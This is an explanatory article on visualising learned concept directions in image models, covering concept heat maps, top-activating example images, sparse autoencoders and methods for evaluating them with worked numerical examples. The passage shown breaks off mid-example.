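# Visualising Learned Concepts in Large Image Models: Heat Maps, Example Images and Generated Images

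## What is a concept direction, and why does it need a picture?

An image model is a neural network that takes in the pixels of an image and computes an output, such as a class label ("goldfinch") or how well the image matches a caption. Along the way, it computes many intermediate numbers. Much of what the model has learned about the visible world, such as stripes, fur, wheels and snow, seems to correspond to directions in the space of those numbers. A direction is a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers, and nobody can tell from reading the list that it represents fur. Visualising a learned concept means turning that list into a picture.

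The work belongs to interpretability, the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs. For years, its main tool for image models was a heat map of the pixels that mattered to a decision. In the doctoral thesis *Sparks of Explainability*, Fel (2024) reports that these maps helped real users find biases in simple settings but did little for them in complex ones. One explanation Fel considers is that a heat map shows where the evidence is but not what it is. Concept directions are an attempt to identify that evidence.

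### From an image to a vector

A convolutional network passes small filters over an image, layer after layer. Each layer produces a grid of H rows and W columns with D numbers at each position, one for each channel (the output of one filter). The D numbers at one position form a vector that describes roughly one patch of the original image.

A vision transformer produces a similar arrangement in a different way. It cuts the image into square patches, turns each patch into a vector called a token, and mixes information between the tokens in a series of blocks. *REDI* (2026), a paper on making these models more efficient, describes one common size of DINOv3, an image encoder from Meta. This model turns an image of 224 by 224 pixels into 196 patch tokens on a 14 by 14 grid, four extra "register" tokens and one summary token, written [CLS]. Each token has 768 numbers. The summary token collects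 information from the whole image. For models without one, researchers can average the patch vectors instead, as Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) do in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*.

An activation, written z, is the vector of numbers a model computes at a given layer for an image or for one patch of it. A patch vector has a location, so a concept found in it can be mapped back onto the image. The summary vector, which represents the whole image, has no location, but Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Activation to Intervention* that it contributes more directly to the model's final prediction.

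### Measuring a concept along a direction

A concept direction v is a vector with as many entries as z, along which (so the working assumption goes) the model represents one concept. The usual measure of how strongly an image expresses the concept is the dot product: multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up the results. Take z = (2, 1, 0) and v = (0.6, 0.8, 0). Then

z · v = 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0 = 2.0.

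This number, the concept activation, is also the length of the shadow that z casts on the line through v, because v has length 1. An image with z = (0, 0, 5) has a longer activation vector but scores 0, because that vector is perpendicular to v. Some researchers prefer the cosine, which divides the dot product by the length of z. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) measures concept strength this way. In the example, the cosine is about 0.89. Doubling every entry of z leaves the cosine unchanged but raises the dot product to 4.0.

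The linear representation hypothesis holds that a concept is a direction in a model's activation space. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sets out a version in which each activation is a weighted sum of a few directions. These directions are nearly perpendicular to one another and come from a dictionary with far more entries than the space has dimensions. The best evidence for the hypothesis is that very simple classifiers, which only compare a dot product with a threshold, detect a wide range of concepts in the activations of large models.

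In the same paper, Fel and colleagues built a dictionary of 32,000 directions for DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3, and found that the directions were more clustered than the hypothesis predicts. They suggest that a concept may be a bounded region around a typical example (a rabbit among animals, brown among colours) rather than an endless line. If so, a picture of a point very far along a direction could show something the model never encounters in practice.

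### Why single neurons will not do

The simplest directions are the axes of the space. The direction (1, 0, 0), for example, picks out the first entry of z, which corresponds to one neuron. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated concepts. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (Pach et al., 2025) shows a neuron in CLIP, OpenAI's model for matching images with captions, for which the images that activate it most strongly range from cellphones to rulers. *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?* (2025) describes another that responds to circles, squares, pink and red.

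The usual explanation is superposition, in which the model represents more concepts than it has dimensions. A space of n dimensions has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with n. Concepts stored this way interfere with each other, because a measurement along one direction picks up a little of every other direction that overlaps with it. The interference is small if only a few concepts are present in any one image.

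Polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition, though. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, note that neurons also become polysemantic when the concept directions are simply rotated relative to them. Suppose a layer has two neurons and the model represents two concepts, along (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6). These directions are perpendicular and do not interfere, yet the first neuron's activation rises with both concepts. Superposition occurs only when the model represents a third concept in the same two dimensions, which forces some directions to overlap. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), which reviews the evidence for language models, still classes superposition as a hypothesis. Under either explanation, it makes sense to picture concepts by looking for directions that combine several neurons.

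### How researchers find directions

Someone who knows in advance which concept they want can use labelled images to find its direction. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) took 50 images that contain an object and 50 that do not, recorded the activations z of ResNet50 (a widely used convolutional network), and fitted a linear classifier. The classifier consists of a vector v and a number b such that z · v + b is positive for images with the object and negative for the rest. The vector, scaled to length 1, is called a concept activation vector, or CAV. Because there were so many dimensions and so few images, the classifier separated the training images perfectly for all 148 concepts tested. Its accuracy on new images averaged 81%, though such a classifier can also pick up things that tend to accompany the concept.

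A simpler method is to take the average activation of images with the concept and subtract the average of those without it. CLIP's text and image encoders share one space, so its concept directions can be found without labelled images. Canizales and colleagues average the vectors of several captions that mention a concept and use the result as the direction.

Other methods start from unlabelled images and let the directions emerge. Matrix factorisation stacks many activation vectors into a table A and looks for two smaller tables whose product comes close to it, A ≈ CD. The rows of D are directions, and the entries of C record how much of each direction every activation contains. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does the same job with a small neural network, in two steps:

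a = σ(W_enc(z − b)), and then ẑ = W_dec a + b.

The encoder turns z into a much longer list a, and the function σ sets most of its entries to zero, for instance by keeping only the K largest. The decoder then rebuilds z as a sum of the few directions whose entries are not zero. Training rewards keeping the rebuilt version, ẑ, close to z with few active entries. Each entry of a is one SAE feature. Its value is the concept activation, and the matching column of W_dec is its direction. Fel and colleagues allowed about eight of 32,000 features to be active per token and still recovered more than 88% of the variation in DINOv2's activations.

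Pach and colleagues tested whether SAE features mean one thing more often than neurons do. They scored each unit by how alike the images that activate it are, and human judges agreed with the score's ranking of two units in 79% of cases. Even when the SAE had no more features than the CLIP layer had neurons, about 90% of its features scored better than the original neurons. Allowing more active features per image increased the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE recovered, from 31% with one feature to 75% with 50, but made the features less distinct.

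Another approach is to build concepts into the classifier from the start. A concept bottleneck model (Koh et al., 2020) first predicts a set of concepts, then computes the class from those predictions. The concepts are easy to inspect and change by hand, but they are specific to that model and do not explain the activations of other existing models.

An SAE is trained for reconstruction and sparsity, without words, so its features have no names. Somebody has to work out what feature 17,204 responds to, and it may not be a concept that people have a word for. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, list ways in which features can fail to match human concepts. "Striped belly" may split into one feature for stripes and another for the belly region. A general feature may miss cases that specialised features cover,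 and concepts that often occur together may merge into one feature. Summary statistics do not remove the need to look at the features. Chiaburu and colleagues found that the standard measures of SAE quality do not correlate with one another or with a test of whether a language model can predict a feature's activations from a description of it.

This also applies to labelled directions. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues remark that researchers scrutinise unlabelled directions but seldom question those they trained themselves, because the label makes it easy to assume that the training worked.

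### Detecting a concept and writing it

So far we have treated v both as the vector that measures how much of a concept an activation contains and as the vector one would add to increase that amount. These two uses can require different vectors. Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025) explain why in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, using a simple model in which an activation is some amount of the concept's own direction plus some amount of a distractor, meaning anything unrelated to the concept.

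Suppose a model represents "boat" along s = (1, 0) and brightness along d = (1, 1). An image with 3 units of boat and 2 of brightness then has the representation z = 3s + 2d = (5, 2). The dot product of z with s is 5 instead of 3 because it includes the brightness. The vector w = (1, −1) is perpendicular to d, so its dot product with z excludes brightness and gives the correct value, 3. This makes w the direction for detecting boats, but it is a poor direction for adding them, because z + w = (6, 1), which is 5 units of boat and only 1 of brightness. Adding s instead gives (6, 2), which has one more unit of boat than z and the same brightness.

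Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) showed this difference in real networks in *Navigating Neural Space*. They used three sets of images in which they controlled the concept, for example by stamping a date on photographs of skin lesions. This let them compute the true writing direction by comparing an image's activations with and without the concept. At every convolutional layer of the network they examined, the difference of means was closer to that direction than the linear classifier was, but the classifier was better at telling the two groups of images apart. The difference of means is therefore the safer choice for changing a concept, while a classifier is safer for finding one.

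In an SAE, the encoder detects a concept and the decoder writes it into the activation. (Doumanoglou and colleagues reverse the terms and call writing a concept into an activation "encoding".) *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025), a study of language models, finds that the two roles can be separate here too, with some features mainly tracking the input and others mainly affecting the output. Steering, which means adding or removing some amount of a direction in a model's activations, may therefore have little effect even when the feature used is an excellent detector.

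### Four kinds of picture, and two ways to judge them

Some of the pictures depend on generative models, which produce new images. A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains two networks against each other. A generator turns a list of random numbers into an image, and a discriminator learns to tell the generator's images from real ones. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images, and it makes a new image by starting from pure noise and removing the noise step by step. The vectors that a generator turns into images form its latent space, where nearby vectors usually give similar images. Interpretability papers often call a classifier's activation space a latent space too, but the two spaces are different, and mapping between them takes some work.

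A concept heat map is an overlay that shows which parts of an image contribute to a concept's activation. Top-activating images are the real images in a dataset that activate a direction most strongly. An optimised image is produced by searching for an image that activates the direction strongly, usually by adjusting the pixels little by little. A generator-based rendering shows the concept strengthened or weakened in an image made by a GAN, a diffusion model or a similar system.

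Each kind of picture can be judged on readability and fidelity. Readability is how well an observer can use the picture to name the concept or predict its activation on other images. Fidelity is how accurately the picture shows what the direction responds to, or what it does, in the model.

A picture can be readable without being accurate, and the reverse. Imagine a bird classifier with a direction that responds to fine black-and-white barring on the wing. A diffusion model renders this direction as a woodpecker with a bright red crown. Everyone who sees the image says "red crown", but red crowns have no effect on the direction's activation, so the picture is readable but wrong. Now suppose that a pixel search produces a grey pattern of tiny broken bars, and that removing any of them lowers the activation. This picture is accurate, but nobody can say what it shows.

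*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) formulates this tension mathematically. It treats an explanation as a distribution of images. To be faithful, the images must reach a required level of activation on average. To be interpretable, their distribution must stay as close as possible to that of natural images. Optimising only for activation tends to produce high-frequency noise, while optimising only for naturalness produces generic images that don't show the concept. It is useful to combine both requirements in one problem, but naturalness is only a proxy for how easily a viewer can interpret the images. A natural photograph of a woodpecker contains a red crown, barred wings, a beak and a tree trunk, and a viewer may not be able to tell which of them the direction responds to.

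## What does a heat map of a concept direction show?

Each patch of an image has its own activation vector, so the simplest concept heat map colours each patch by the measured strength of the concept in its vector.

### The simplest map

Suppose a layer divides an image into a 2 by 2 grid, with two numbers at each position. The concept direction is v = (0.6, 0.8). The classifier that produced it also learned a bias of −1, a fixed amount it adds to every image's score. The map's value at each position is the dot product of v with the two numbers there, plus a quarter of the bias, −0.25.

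| Position | Local activation | Dot product with v | With its share of the bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | (1, 2) | 2.2 | 1.95 |
| Top right | (0, 0) | 0 | −0.25 |
| Bottom left | (2, 0) | 1.2 | 0.95 |
| Bottom right | (0, 1) | 0.8 | 0.55 |

The last column adds up to 3.2, which is exactly the classifier's score for the whole image (4.2 from the dot products, minus 1). For a grid of H rows and W columns, the value at row i and column j is

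m(i, j) = v · z(i, j) + b / (H × W).

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues use this formula for the labelled directions they found in ResNet50. They include the bias because it can dominate the score. Without it, a map might be positive everywhere on an image that the classifier rejects. Spreading the bias evenly is only a convention, since the bias does not come from any part of the image. One could instead subtract the average activation at each position, but that requires other images to average over.

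To turn the grid into a picture, the researchers enlarge it to the size of the image, blur it slightly and set negative values to zero. The last step hides the evidence against the concept. In the example, it removes the −0.25, so the visible values add up to 3.45 instead of 3.2.

Even this simple map can show that a direction does not match its label. For "car", the direction from an ordinary classifier often highlighted wheels and stretches of road. When researchers instead trained a direction to make its map match the cars' outlines, the highlighting spread more evenly over the bodywork. Similar maps showed that a "building" direction relied on an upper corner of the image.

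### What enlarging the map assumes

Deep layers have coarse grids. If a 7 by 7 grid covers an image of 224 by 224 pixels, each value corresponds to a square of 32 by 32 pixels. The smooth outlines in the overlay come from interpolating between these 49 values, not from the model.

Enlarging the heat map also assumes that each position describes the pixels beneath it. In a deep network, the pixels that can influence a position, called its receptive field, cover an area much larger than one grid square. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* that in ResNet50 this area is most or all of the image. In a photograph of a bird, a position over the wing may therefore hold information about the head.

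They tested how much this matters by replacing ResNet50's features with those of a BagNet, a network in which each position depends only on one small patch. Their accuracy in recovering the species from the concept scores fell from 72% to 43%, so much of the information in the original scores had evidently come from outside the local patch. Even with local features, when every image of a species had the same concept labels, the model learned to use the head as a stand-in for body, wing and tail concepts. An accurate map of its "striped wing" direction could therefore highlight the bird's head.

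The problem is worse in vision transformers, whose blocks mix information between tokens. De Santis, Campi and colleagues (2024) restrict the maps in *Visual-TCAV* to convolutional networks and cite this mixing as a reason maps of transformer tokens would be less reliable. Earlier layers have finer grids and smaller receptive fields, but they may not represent the concept yet. In the paper's examples, early layers gave a sharper map for "pews" but barely detected "car".

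### Following gradients or hiding pixels

One way to avoid enlarging a grid is to trace the concept activation back to the pixels. The gradient of the activation with respect to a pixel is the rate at which the activation changes as that pixel changes:

M(pixel) = ∂(v · z) / ∂(pixel).

In *Concept Saliency Maps to Visualize Relevant Features in Deep Generative Models*, Brocki and Chung (2019) applied this to a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short vector and then rebuilds the image from it. They trained the network on celebrity photographs and used a difference of means to find directions for attributes such as "smiling".

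Plain gradients give noisy maps, which two rules are meant to clean up. Guided backpropagation passes only positive gradients back through the network, and Rectified Gradient passes only those that make a large enough contribution. For the same "smiling" direction, guided backpropagation highlighted the mouth and chin and Rectified Gradient highlighted the teeth and cheeks, so the choice of rule affects what a viewer would take the concept to be.

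Brocki and Chung also pasted coloured squares onto some of the faces and looked for the direction that represented the square. With blue squares, the map highlighted the square. With black squares, the map did not highlight the square at all, even though the concept activation still separated images with a square from those without one. They therefore attribute the failure to the gradient calculation rather than the direction.

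Gradients also describe only small changes. Suppose a "stripes" activation has levelled off because the image is already full of stripes. Changing any one pixel then has almost no effect, so the gradient is close to zero even though the stripes cause the high activation. To address this, Integrated Gradients averages the gradients along a gradual path from a baseline, such as a black image, to the real image. Multiplying each pixel's average gradient by how much the pixel has changed in value gives contributions that add up to the total change in activation. These contributions depend on the baseline. If the baseline is black, any black pixel in the real image gets a contribution of zero because its value has not changed.

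Masking methods hide parts of the image and measure how the model's output changes. The best known is RISE, which Petsiuk and colleagues introduced in 2018. It creates thousands of copies of the image, each with a different random pattern of regions blacked out, and runs the model on all of them. A pixel's value is the average score of the copies in which it was visible. If the concept activation averages 3.0 when one pixel is visible and 1.2 when another is, the first pixel is brighter on the map. RISE was designed for class scores, but it works just as well with a concept activation. It does not use gradients or assume that the grid lines up with the image. However, each map requires thousands of runs, on blacked-out images unlike any the model saw in training.

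### How bright should the map be?

Most heat maps scale their colours so that the highest value in each image is bright red. This is a poor choice for concepts, because even images without the concept will show some bright red.

De Santis and colleagues set the scale from example images instead. They find the direction by a difference of means, average it over positions, compute the dot product at each position and set negative results to zero. They then summarise each example image's map by its contraharmonic mean, the sum of the squared values divided by the sum of the values. For the dot products in the table above, this is 6.92 / 4.2 ≈ 1.65, compared with an ordinary average of 1.05 and a maximum of 2.2. It gives bright areas more weight than the average does, without depending on a single point as the maximum does. They set the top of the scale to the median contraharmonic mean for images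 with the concept, and the bottom to the median for images without it.

To test the scaling, De Santis and colleagues trained a small network on photographs of cucumbers, taxis and zebras. Each photograph had a letter in a coloured square pasted on it: C for cucumbers, T for taxis and Z for zebras. On images without the C, maps stretched image by image had an average brightness of 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 1. With the scale set from examples, the average was 0.003. On images that did contain the letter, the two kinds of map overlapped with it about equally well, so the main problem with stretching the colours image by image was false alarms when the concept was absent.

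### Testing whether a map is right

Deletion and insertion tests check a map against the model's behaviour. In a deletion test, researchers remove parts of the image step by step, starting with those brightest on the map, and record the score after each step. If the map is accurate, the score should drop quickly, so a low average is good. An insertion test starts from a blank or blurred image and restores the parts in the same order, so a high average is good.

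If deleting a patch in the 2 by 2 example sets its activation to zero without affecting the others, deleting from brightest to dimmest takes the score from 3.2 to 1.0, −0.2, −1.0 and −1.0. These five scores average 0.4. In the opposite order, the scores are 3.2, 3.2, 2.4, 1.2 and −1.0, which average 1.8. In a real network, deleting one patch also changes the activations of its neighbours, and an image full of holes may disrupt the model's processing for reasons unrelated to the concept.

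Another test compares the map with a segmentation mask, an outline of the concept drawn by a person. A common measure is intersection over union, the area that the map and the mask share divided by the total area they cover together. Where no outlines exist, a marked point can be used instead. *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Aysel, Cai and Prugel-Bennett, 2025) used the marked centres of 12 body parts in CUB to test maps of directions in ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet50. For the concept that contributed most to each classification, the centre of the correct body part fell in the brightest twelfth of the map in only 13.3% of cases, compared with about 8% for a random twelfth of the image. Even the brightest half missed it in 41% of cases, compared with 50% for a random half.

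These results are poor, but the maps may not be the cause. Aysel and colleagues also found that the most important concept was present in only 49% of the test images. For one bird with a black throat, the most important concept was "white throat". A map of such a direction can accurately show where the direction responds and still miss the throat, because the direction is responding to something else. Overlap with a mask measures whether the direction and the map together match a person's idea of the concept, so a low score does not show which of them is wrong.

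In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues tested heat maps without using masks. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, and made new heat maps. A map that explains what the network has learned should change when the learned weights are removed. Plain gradient maps changed, but guided backpropagation produced nearly the same picture when they randomised the upper layers. It was acting partly as an edge detector, outlining whatever was in the photograph. This is a reason for caution about the sharper of the 2019 face maps, and about any map that looks convincing because it follows an object's edges. A similar check for concept maps is to replace v with a random direction and see whether the map changes.

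### Better directions and better targets

*ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) aims to improve the map by improving the direction. A language model lists visual attributes for each class, such as "yellow beak", and a segmentation model outlines them in photographs. The direction for "yellow beak" is the average activation of 100 outlined beaks minus the average for 100 outlined regions of other concepts. Using outlined regions keeps the rest of the bird and the background out of the average. The map is then computed much as in Visual-TCAV.

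ConEx then combines the concept maps into one explanation of the model's decision. It multiplies each concept map by a map of what mattered for the class, weights it by how much the class probability falls when the concept's region is blanked out, and adds up the results. For ResNet50 on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the combined map scored 59.1 on insertion and 8.5 on deletion. The best of the eight other methods scored 58.0 and 9.5, and RISE scored 54.0 and 13.3. The weighting step may account for part of this lead, because it measures nearly the same thing as the deletion test. The scores apply to the combined map, not to the map of any one concept.

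In one comparison, Elisha and colleagues changed only how ConEx builds its directions. When they built them from whole images, as Visual-TCAV does, insertion fell from 59.2 to 57.0 and deletion worsened from 8.3 to 10.6. In a separate study, 58 people saw an image with one concept highlighted and chose the matching concept from five candidates. They were right 72% of the time with ConEx, compared with 58% and 34% with two older methods and 20% expected from guessing. Each method supplied its own concepts as well as its own pictures, so the study does not isolate the effect of the heat maps.

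Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, found that heat maps from transformers are often unreliable because the local activations themselves are unreliable. They studied models including CLIP and Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, a language model that accepts images. In a photograph of a dog reflected in a car mirror, the maps for "animal" and "person" both highlighted the dog. Across a dataset of labelled surfaces, even at the best layer, only about 40% of the tokens on a concept had higher activations than 98% of the tokens from images without it. The strongest activations were much more reliable. Judging whether a concept was present from the single most active token gave an F1 score (which combines missed cases and false alarms) of 0.83 on COCO, a set of everyday photographs. The best alternative, asking the model directly, reached 0.69. For most concepts, detection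 worked best with a threshold that only 5–10% of the tokens on the concept exceeded.

Goldberg and colleagues then used these "SuperActivators" to make heat maps. A conventional map shows which parts of the image make its activations resemble the global direction v. They replaced v with the average activation of the SuperActivators in that image, and compared this local target with the global one using nine heat-map methods, including RISE and Integrated Gradients. On COCO and on a set of essays, the local target matched or beat the global one in overlap with human labels for all nine methods. It also gave better insertion and deletion scores for all nine.

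The improved map shows which parts of the image resemble its SuperActivator patches. If the SuperActivators for "person" lie on a red coat, their average contains information about red cloth as well as about people. The map helps to find the person, but it is a less direct picture of v. Comparing the two maps' insertion and deletion scores also requires care, because the scores track similarity to the target and each map has a different target. The comparison left out images without any SuperActivators, where the method has no local target.

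### Making the map add up exactly

All these methods explain networks that were not designed to be explainable. *FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) instead changes the network so that every concept activation is an exact sum of pixel contributions.

An ordinary layer multiplies its input x by some weights, adds a bias, and sets negative results to zero. The bias is a problem because it belongs to no pixel. FaCT uses B-cos layers, which have no bias. Each unit has a weight vector w of length 1 and computes

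output = (w · x) × |cos(w, x)|^(B − 1),

where B is a number greater than 1 chosen by the designer. The extra factor shrinks the output unless the input points in nearly the same direction as w, which encourages the weights to look like the patterns they detect.

For B = 2, w = (0.6, 0.8) and x = (1, 2), the dot product is 2.2 and the cosine is about 0.984, so the output is about 2.16. Multiplying the weights by the cosine gives effective weights of about (0.59, 0.79) for this input. The first entry of x therefore contributes about 0.59 and the second about 1.57, which add up to the output of about 2.16.

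The same holds for a stack of these layers. For a given image, each layer amounts to multiplying by a table of effective weights, and the product of these tables maps the pixels to the activations. FaCT then inserts a sparse autoencoder (SAE) whose encoder also has no bias. Setting some of the encoder's outputs to zero is the same as multiplying them by zero, so the sum remains exact. Each SAE feature's total activation over the image is therefore exactly the sum of its pixel contributions, which the heat map shows at full resolution. The rest of the network receives only the SAE's reconstruction, so its class scores are also exact sums of contributions from concepts.

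This solves the problems of the bias and the coarse grid. However, the effective weights depend on the image, so editing a pixel changes them. Removing a pixel that contributes 0.5 to the activation therefore does not necessarily lower the activation by 0.5. FaCT also requires a B-cos network, so it cannot explain an existing model of another kind. Adding the SAE reduced the B-cos networks' accuracy on ImageNet by less than 3%.

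Parchami-Araghi and colleagues introduce the C² score to measure whether a concept picks out the same sort of thing in different images. They compute DINOv2 features for every pixel of an image and average them, weighting pixels by the brightness of the heat map, to get a vector describing what the map highlights. They compare these vectors across images by cosine similarity, giving more weight to images that activate the concept strongly, and subtract the score of random heat maps. FaCT's concepts scored 0.37, compared with 0.09 for the individual channels of the B-cos network. Both had exact heat maps, so the difference reflects the advantage of SAE features over channels and provides little evidence about the maps.

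A concept-deletion test removed concepts from most to least important and measured how much the class score and accuracy fell. Both fell faster when concepts were ranked by FaCT's contributions than when they were ranked by two older measures of importance. In early layers, much of the drop came from a few concepts that were active in every image, but FaCT still did better when those were kept. These results support FaCT's account of which concepts matter to a decision, but the test does not measure which pixels matter to a concept.

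In a test of the heat maps, 38 volunteers rated how interpretable concepts were on a scale from 1 to 5. For each concept, one group saw the ten images that activated it most with heat maps, and another group saw the same images without them. The paper reports that heat maps raised the ratings of concepts from early layers by about half a point on average, but this comparison includes only concepts whose average rating without heat maps was 2.5 or lower.

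Selecting concepts this way makes regression to the mean likely. With 38 people in ten groups, only about four rated each version of a concept. A concept that a large crowd would rate 3 might get 2.25 from four strict judges and so be included in the comparison. Four other people would probably rate it closer to 3, with or without a heat map. Some of the half-point gain would therefore appear even if the maps had no effect, and measuring how much would require a comparison over all 200 concepts. The study also measured whether people felt that a concept was interpretable, which is easier to achieve than understanding it. In a more demanding test, people have to click where a feature fires.

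### What the location leaves open

In an example from De Santis and colleagues, even a perfect map can cover a golf ball without showing whether the model recognised its round shape, its dimples or something else. If the direction is an unnamed SAE feature, a bright patch on the ball could mean "white", "dimpled", "round" or "small object on grass", because all of these properties occupy the same pixels.

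Some evidence has no location in the image, so a heat map cannot highlight it. In the experiment with letters, the network trained only on images with letters did not use the Z and classified any image without a C or a T as a zebra. Its evidence for a zebra was the absence of those two letters, which is not located in any one patch.

A heat map can still rule out some explanations. The instructions for the FaCT study show a set of images that all seem to share the colour black, but the heat maps do not cover all of the black areas, as they would if black were the concept. This works better with several images than with one. A single map of a golf ball fits many explanations, but if maps for the same direction also highlight a strawberry and a thimble, "dimpled" becomes much more likely than "white" or "round".

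## What do the images that activate a direction most strongly reveal?

Researchers can check whether a direction that highlights a golf ball also responds to strawberries and thimbles. They run a dataset through the model, compute the concept activation of every image, and display the highest-scoring ones, often in a grid of nine or 16. The method needs no training or optimisation and works for any direction, so it is a common first step with an unnamed SAE feature.

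### Ranking the images

The order of the images depends on the score. Suppose v = (0.6, 0.8), and compare two photographs:

| Photograph | Activation | Dot product with v | Cosine with v |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour | (6, 0) | 3.6 | 0.6 |
| Buoy | (1.2, 1.6) | 2.0 | 1.0 |

The dot product ranks the harbour first, while the cosine ranks the buoy first. The harbour has more of the concept in absolute terms, but most of its long activation vector represents other things. Under the dot product, images with unusually long vectors can rank near the top for many directions. The cosine can rank an image highly even when the model detects very little in it, as long as its short activation vector points along v.

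An SAE feature's activation matches neither score exactly, because the encoder has its own weights and often keeps only the K highest-scoring features active. An image that overlaps substantially with a feature's direction can still have an activation of 0 for that feature if K other features score higher.

Models with patch vectors produce many activations per image, which researchers have to combine into one. Suppose one image has a single patch with an activation of 10 and 195 patches at 0, while another has all 196 patches at 1. The first image ranks higher by maximum (10 against 1), and the second ranks higher by average (1 against 0.05). Ranking by maximum therefore tends to find small objects, while ranking by average tends to find textures and backgrounds. In one paper, Chiaburu and colleagues use the average to choose images for labelling a feature and the maximum to calculate how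 alike the feature's images are.

*VisualScratchpad* (Lim, Choi and colleagues, 2026) adds another way to rank an image's features in language models that accept images. It weights each patch by how much attention the language model gives it while processing a particular word, so features from the regions the model is using rank higher.

### Crops, weaker activations and contrasts

Cropping a photograph to its most active patch removes content unrelated to the concept, but it can also remove part of what caused the activation, because a patch in a transformer also holds information from elsewhere in the image. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, describe a CLIP feature that seems to detect open mouths. When they traced its activation back to the input patches, they found that it also depended on eyes and a nose, which made "roaring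 face" a better description. A crop of the mouth would have left out the eyes and nose. When they inserted patches into images, the traced patches controlled the feature's activation better than the most active patches did.

Looking only at the top of the ranking can hide some of what a direction responds to. For example, a direction might respond to parrots with activations between 6 and 9 and to yellow taxis with activations between 2 and 4. If the dataset has a few hundred parrots, the top 16 images will all be parrots, and this polysemantic direction will seem to respond to nothing else. Taking four images from each quarter of the activation range would reveal the taxis. However, weak activations may only be interference from overlapping directions. Goldberg and colleagues found that the strongest activations are the most reliable, so not every odd image lower down should be treated as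 a second meaning.

The same problem affects comparisons between features. To check that the features of one SAE represent different things, Pach and colleagues compared the top 16 images of every pair of features. Only about 16,000 of 75 million pairs shared any image. But ImageNet has roughly 1,200 training images per class, so two features that both respond to golden retrievers could easily have no top images in common.

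When the images have labels, researchers can look at everything that activates a feature. Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, listed the ImageNet classes that activate each SAE feature in DINOv2. They then found the smallest category containing all of them in WordNet, a hierarchy of word meanings, and calculated

coverage = (classes that activate the feature) / (all ImageNet classes in that category).

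At layer 24, most features responded either to one class or to many dissimilar classes. At layer 36, 90 features exactly matched a category of several classes, such as whales, woodwind instruments or warships. Across all layers, 479 of 491,520 SAE features had a coverage above 0.99. Only six of 491,520 random vectors and none of the 61,440 original neurons did.

The SAE features clearly beat both baselines, but 479 is only about 0.1% of them. The measure is strict. If a whale feature also responds to teapots, the smallest category containing both includes most of ImageNet, so the coverage falls below 1%. A feature for stripes would also fail, even though it represents a single concept, because stripes occur on zebras, shirts and flags.

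Images with low activation show what the direction does not respond to. Suppose the top images all show yellow taxis in city streets. If a yellow school bus in a city street has an activation near zero, that rules out "yellow vehicle". A random image, such as a dog on a beach, rules out almost nothing. Chiaburu and colleagues mix five strongly activating images with five random ones when they test whether a label predicts a feature's activations. Random images expose labels that are far too broad, but they rarely separate two close candidates. The choice of images also affects automatic labelling, because a language model can base its label only on the examples it receives.

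### What the top images leave undecided

The main advantage of top-activating images is that they are real photographs, so they show activations the model produces on natural inputs, and viewers know how to interpret them. An optimised image may produce activations that no natural photograph does, and viewers may not know how to interpret it.

Attributes can occur together in real images. In *Beyond Interpretability* (2025), the top images for one SAE feature show birds with white throats and black eyes. A shared attribute is stronger evidence of what the feature responds to if it is rare in the dataset. If 80% of the birds in a dataset had black eyes and 20% had white throats, ten randomly chosen birds would all have black eyes about 11% of the time, but would all have white throats only about once in ten million times.

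Comparing attributes with their base rates would therefore suggest that the feature responds to the white throat, but it might instead respond to a dark band that borders the throat on all of these birds. Distinguishing the two would require a bird with only one of these markings, and the dataset may not contain one. More photographs of the same species would not help, because they would show both markings.

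The highest-ranked images can also be unrepresentative. In the earlier boat example, the bright photograph with 3 units of boat scores 5 along the boat direction, while a photograph with 4 units of boat and no brightness would score only 4. Images in which the concept and the distractor are both strong rank highest, so a viewer would see mostly bright boats and might think brightness is part of the concept.

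The images show what activates a direction, but not how it affects later processing in the model. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) cautions that a coherent set of top images may not establish that the direction influences the model's output. Testing for influence requires an intervention. Lim and colleagues examined a language model that wrongly described an elderly person with a walking frame as sitting. Features associated with wheelchairs and sitting were active, and when the researchers removed them, the answer changed to "standing". The effect of an intervention does not always match the images. Pach and colleagues report that strengthening a "golden retriever" feature could make a language model produce text about dogs of any kind. They suggest that the language model may not distinguish breeds as finely as the image encoder does.

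### Measuring how alike the images are

Nobody can inspect a grid for each of 100,000 features. Pach and colleagues' measure of how alike a feature's images are, which they call the MonoSemanticity score, automates the comparison. A separate image encoder, DINOv2 in their main results, turns every image into a vector, and the cosine between two vectors gives the similarity s of the two images. The feature's activations are rescaled so that the lowest in the dataset becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. The score is the average similarity over all pairs of different images, weighted by the product of their rescaled activations a:

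MS = Σ aₙ aₘ sₙₘ / Σ aₙ aₘ.

Take four images with rescaled activations of 1, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.

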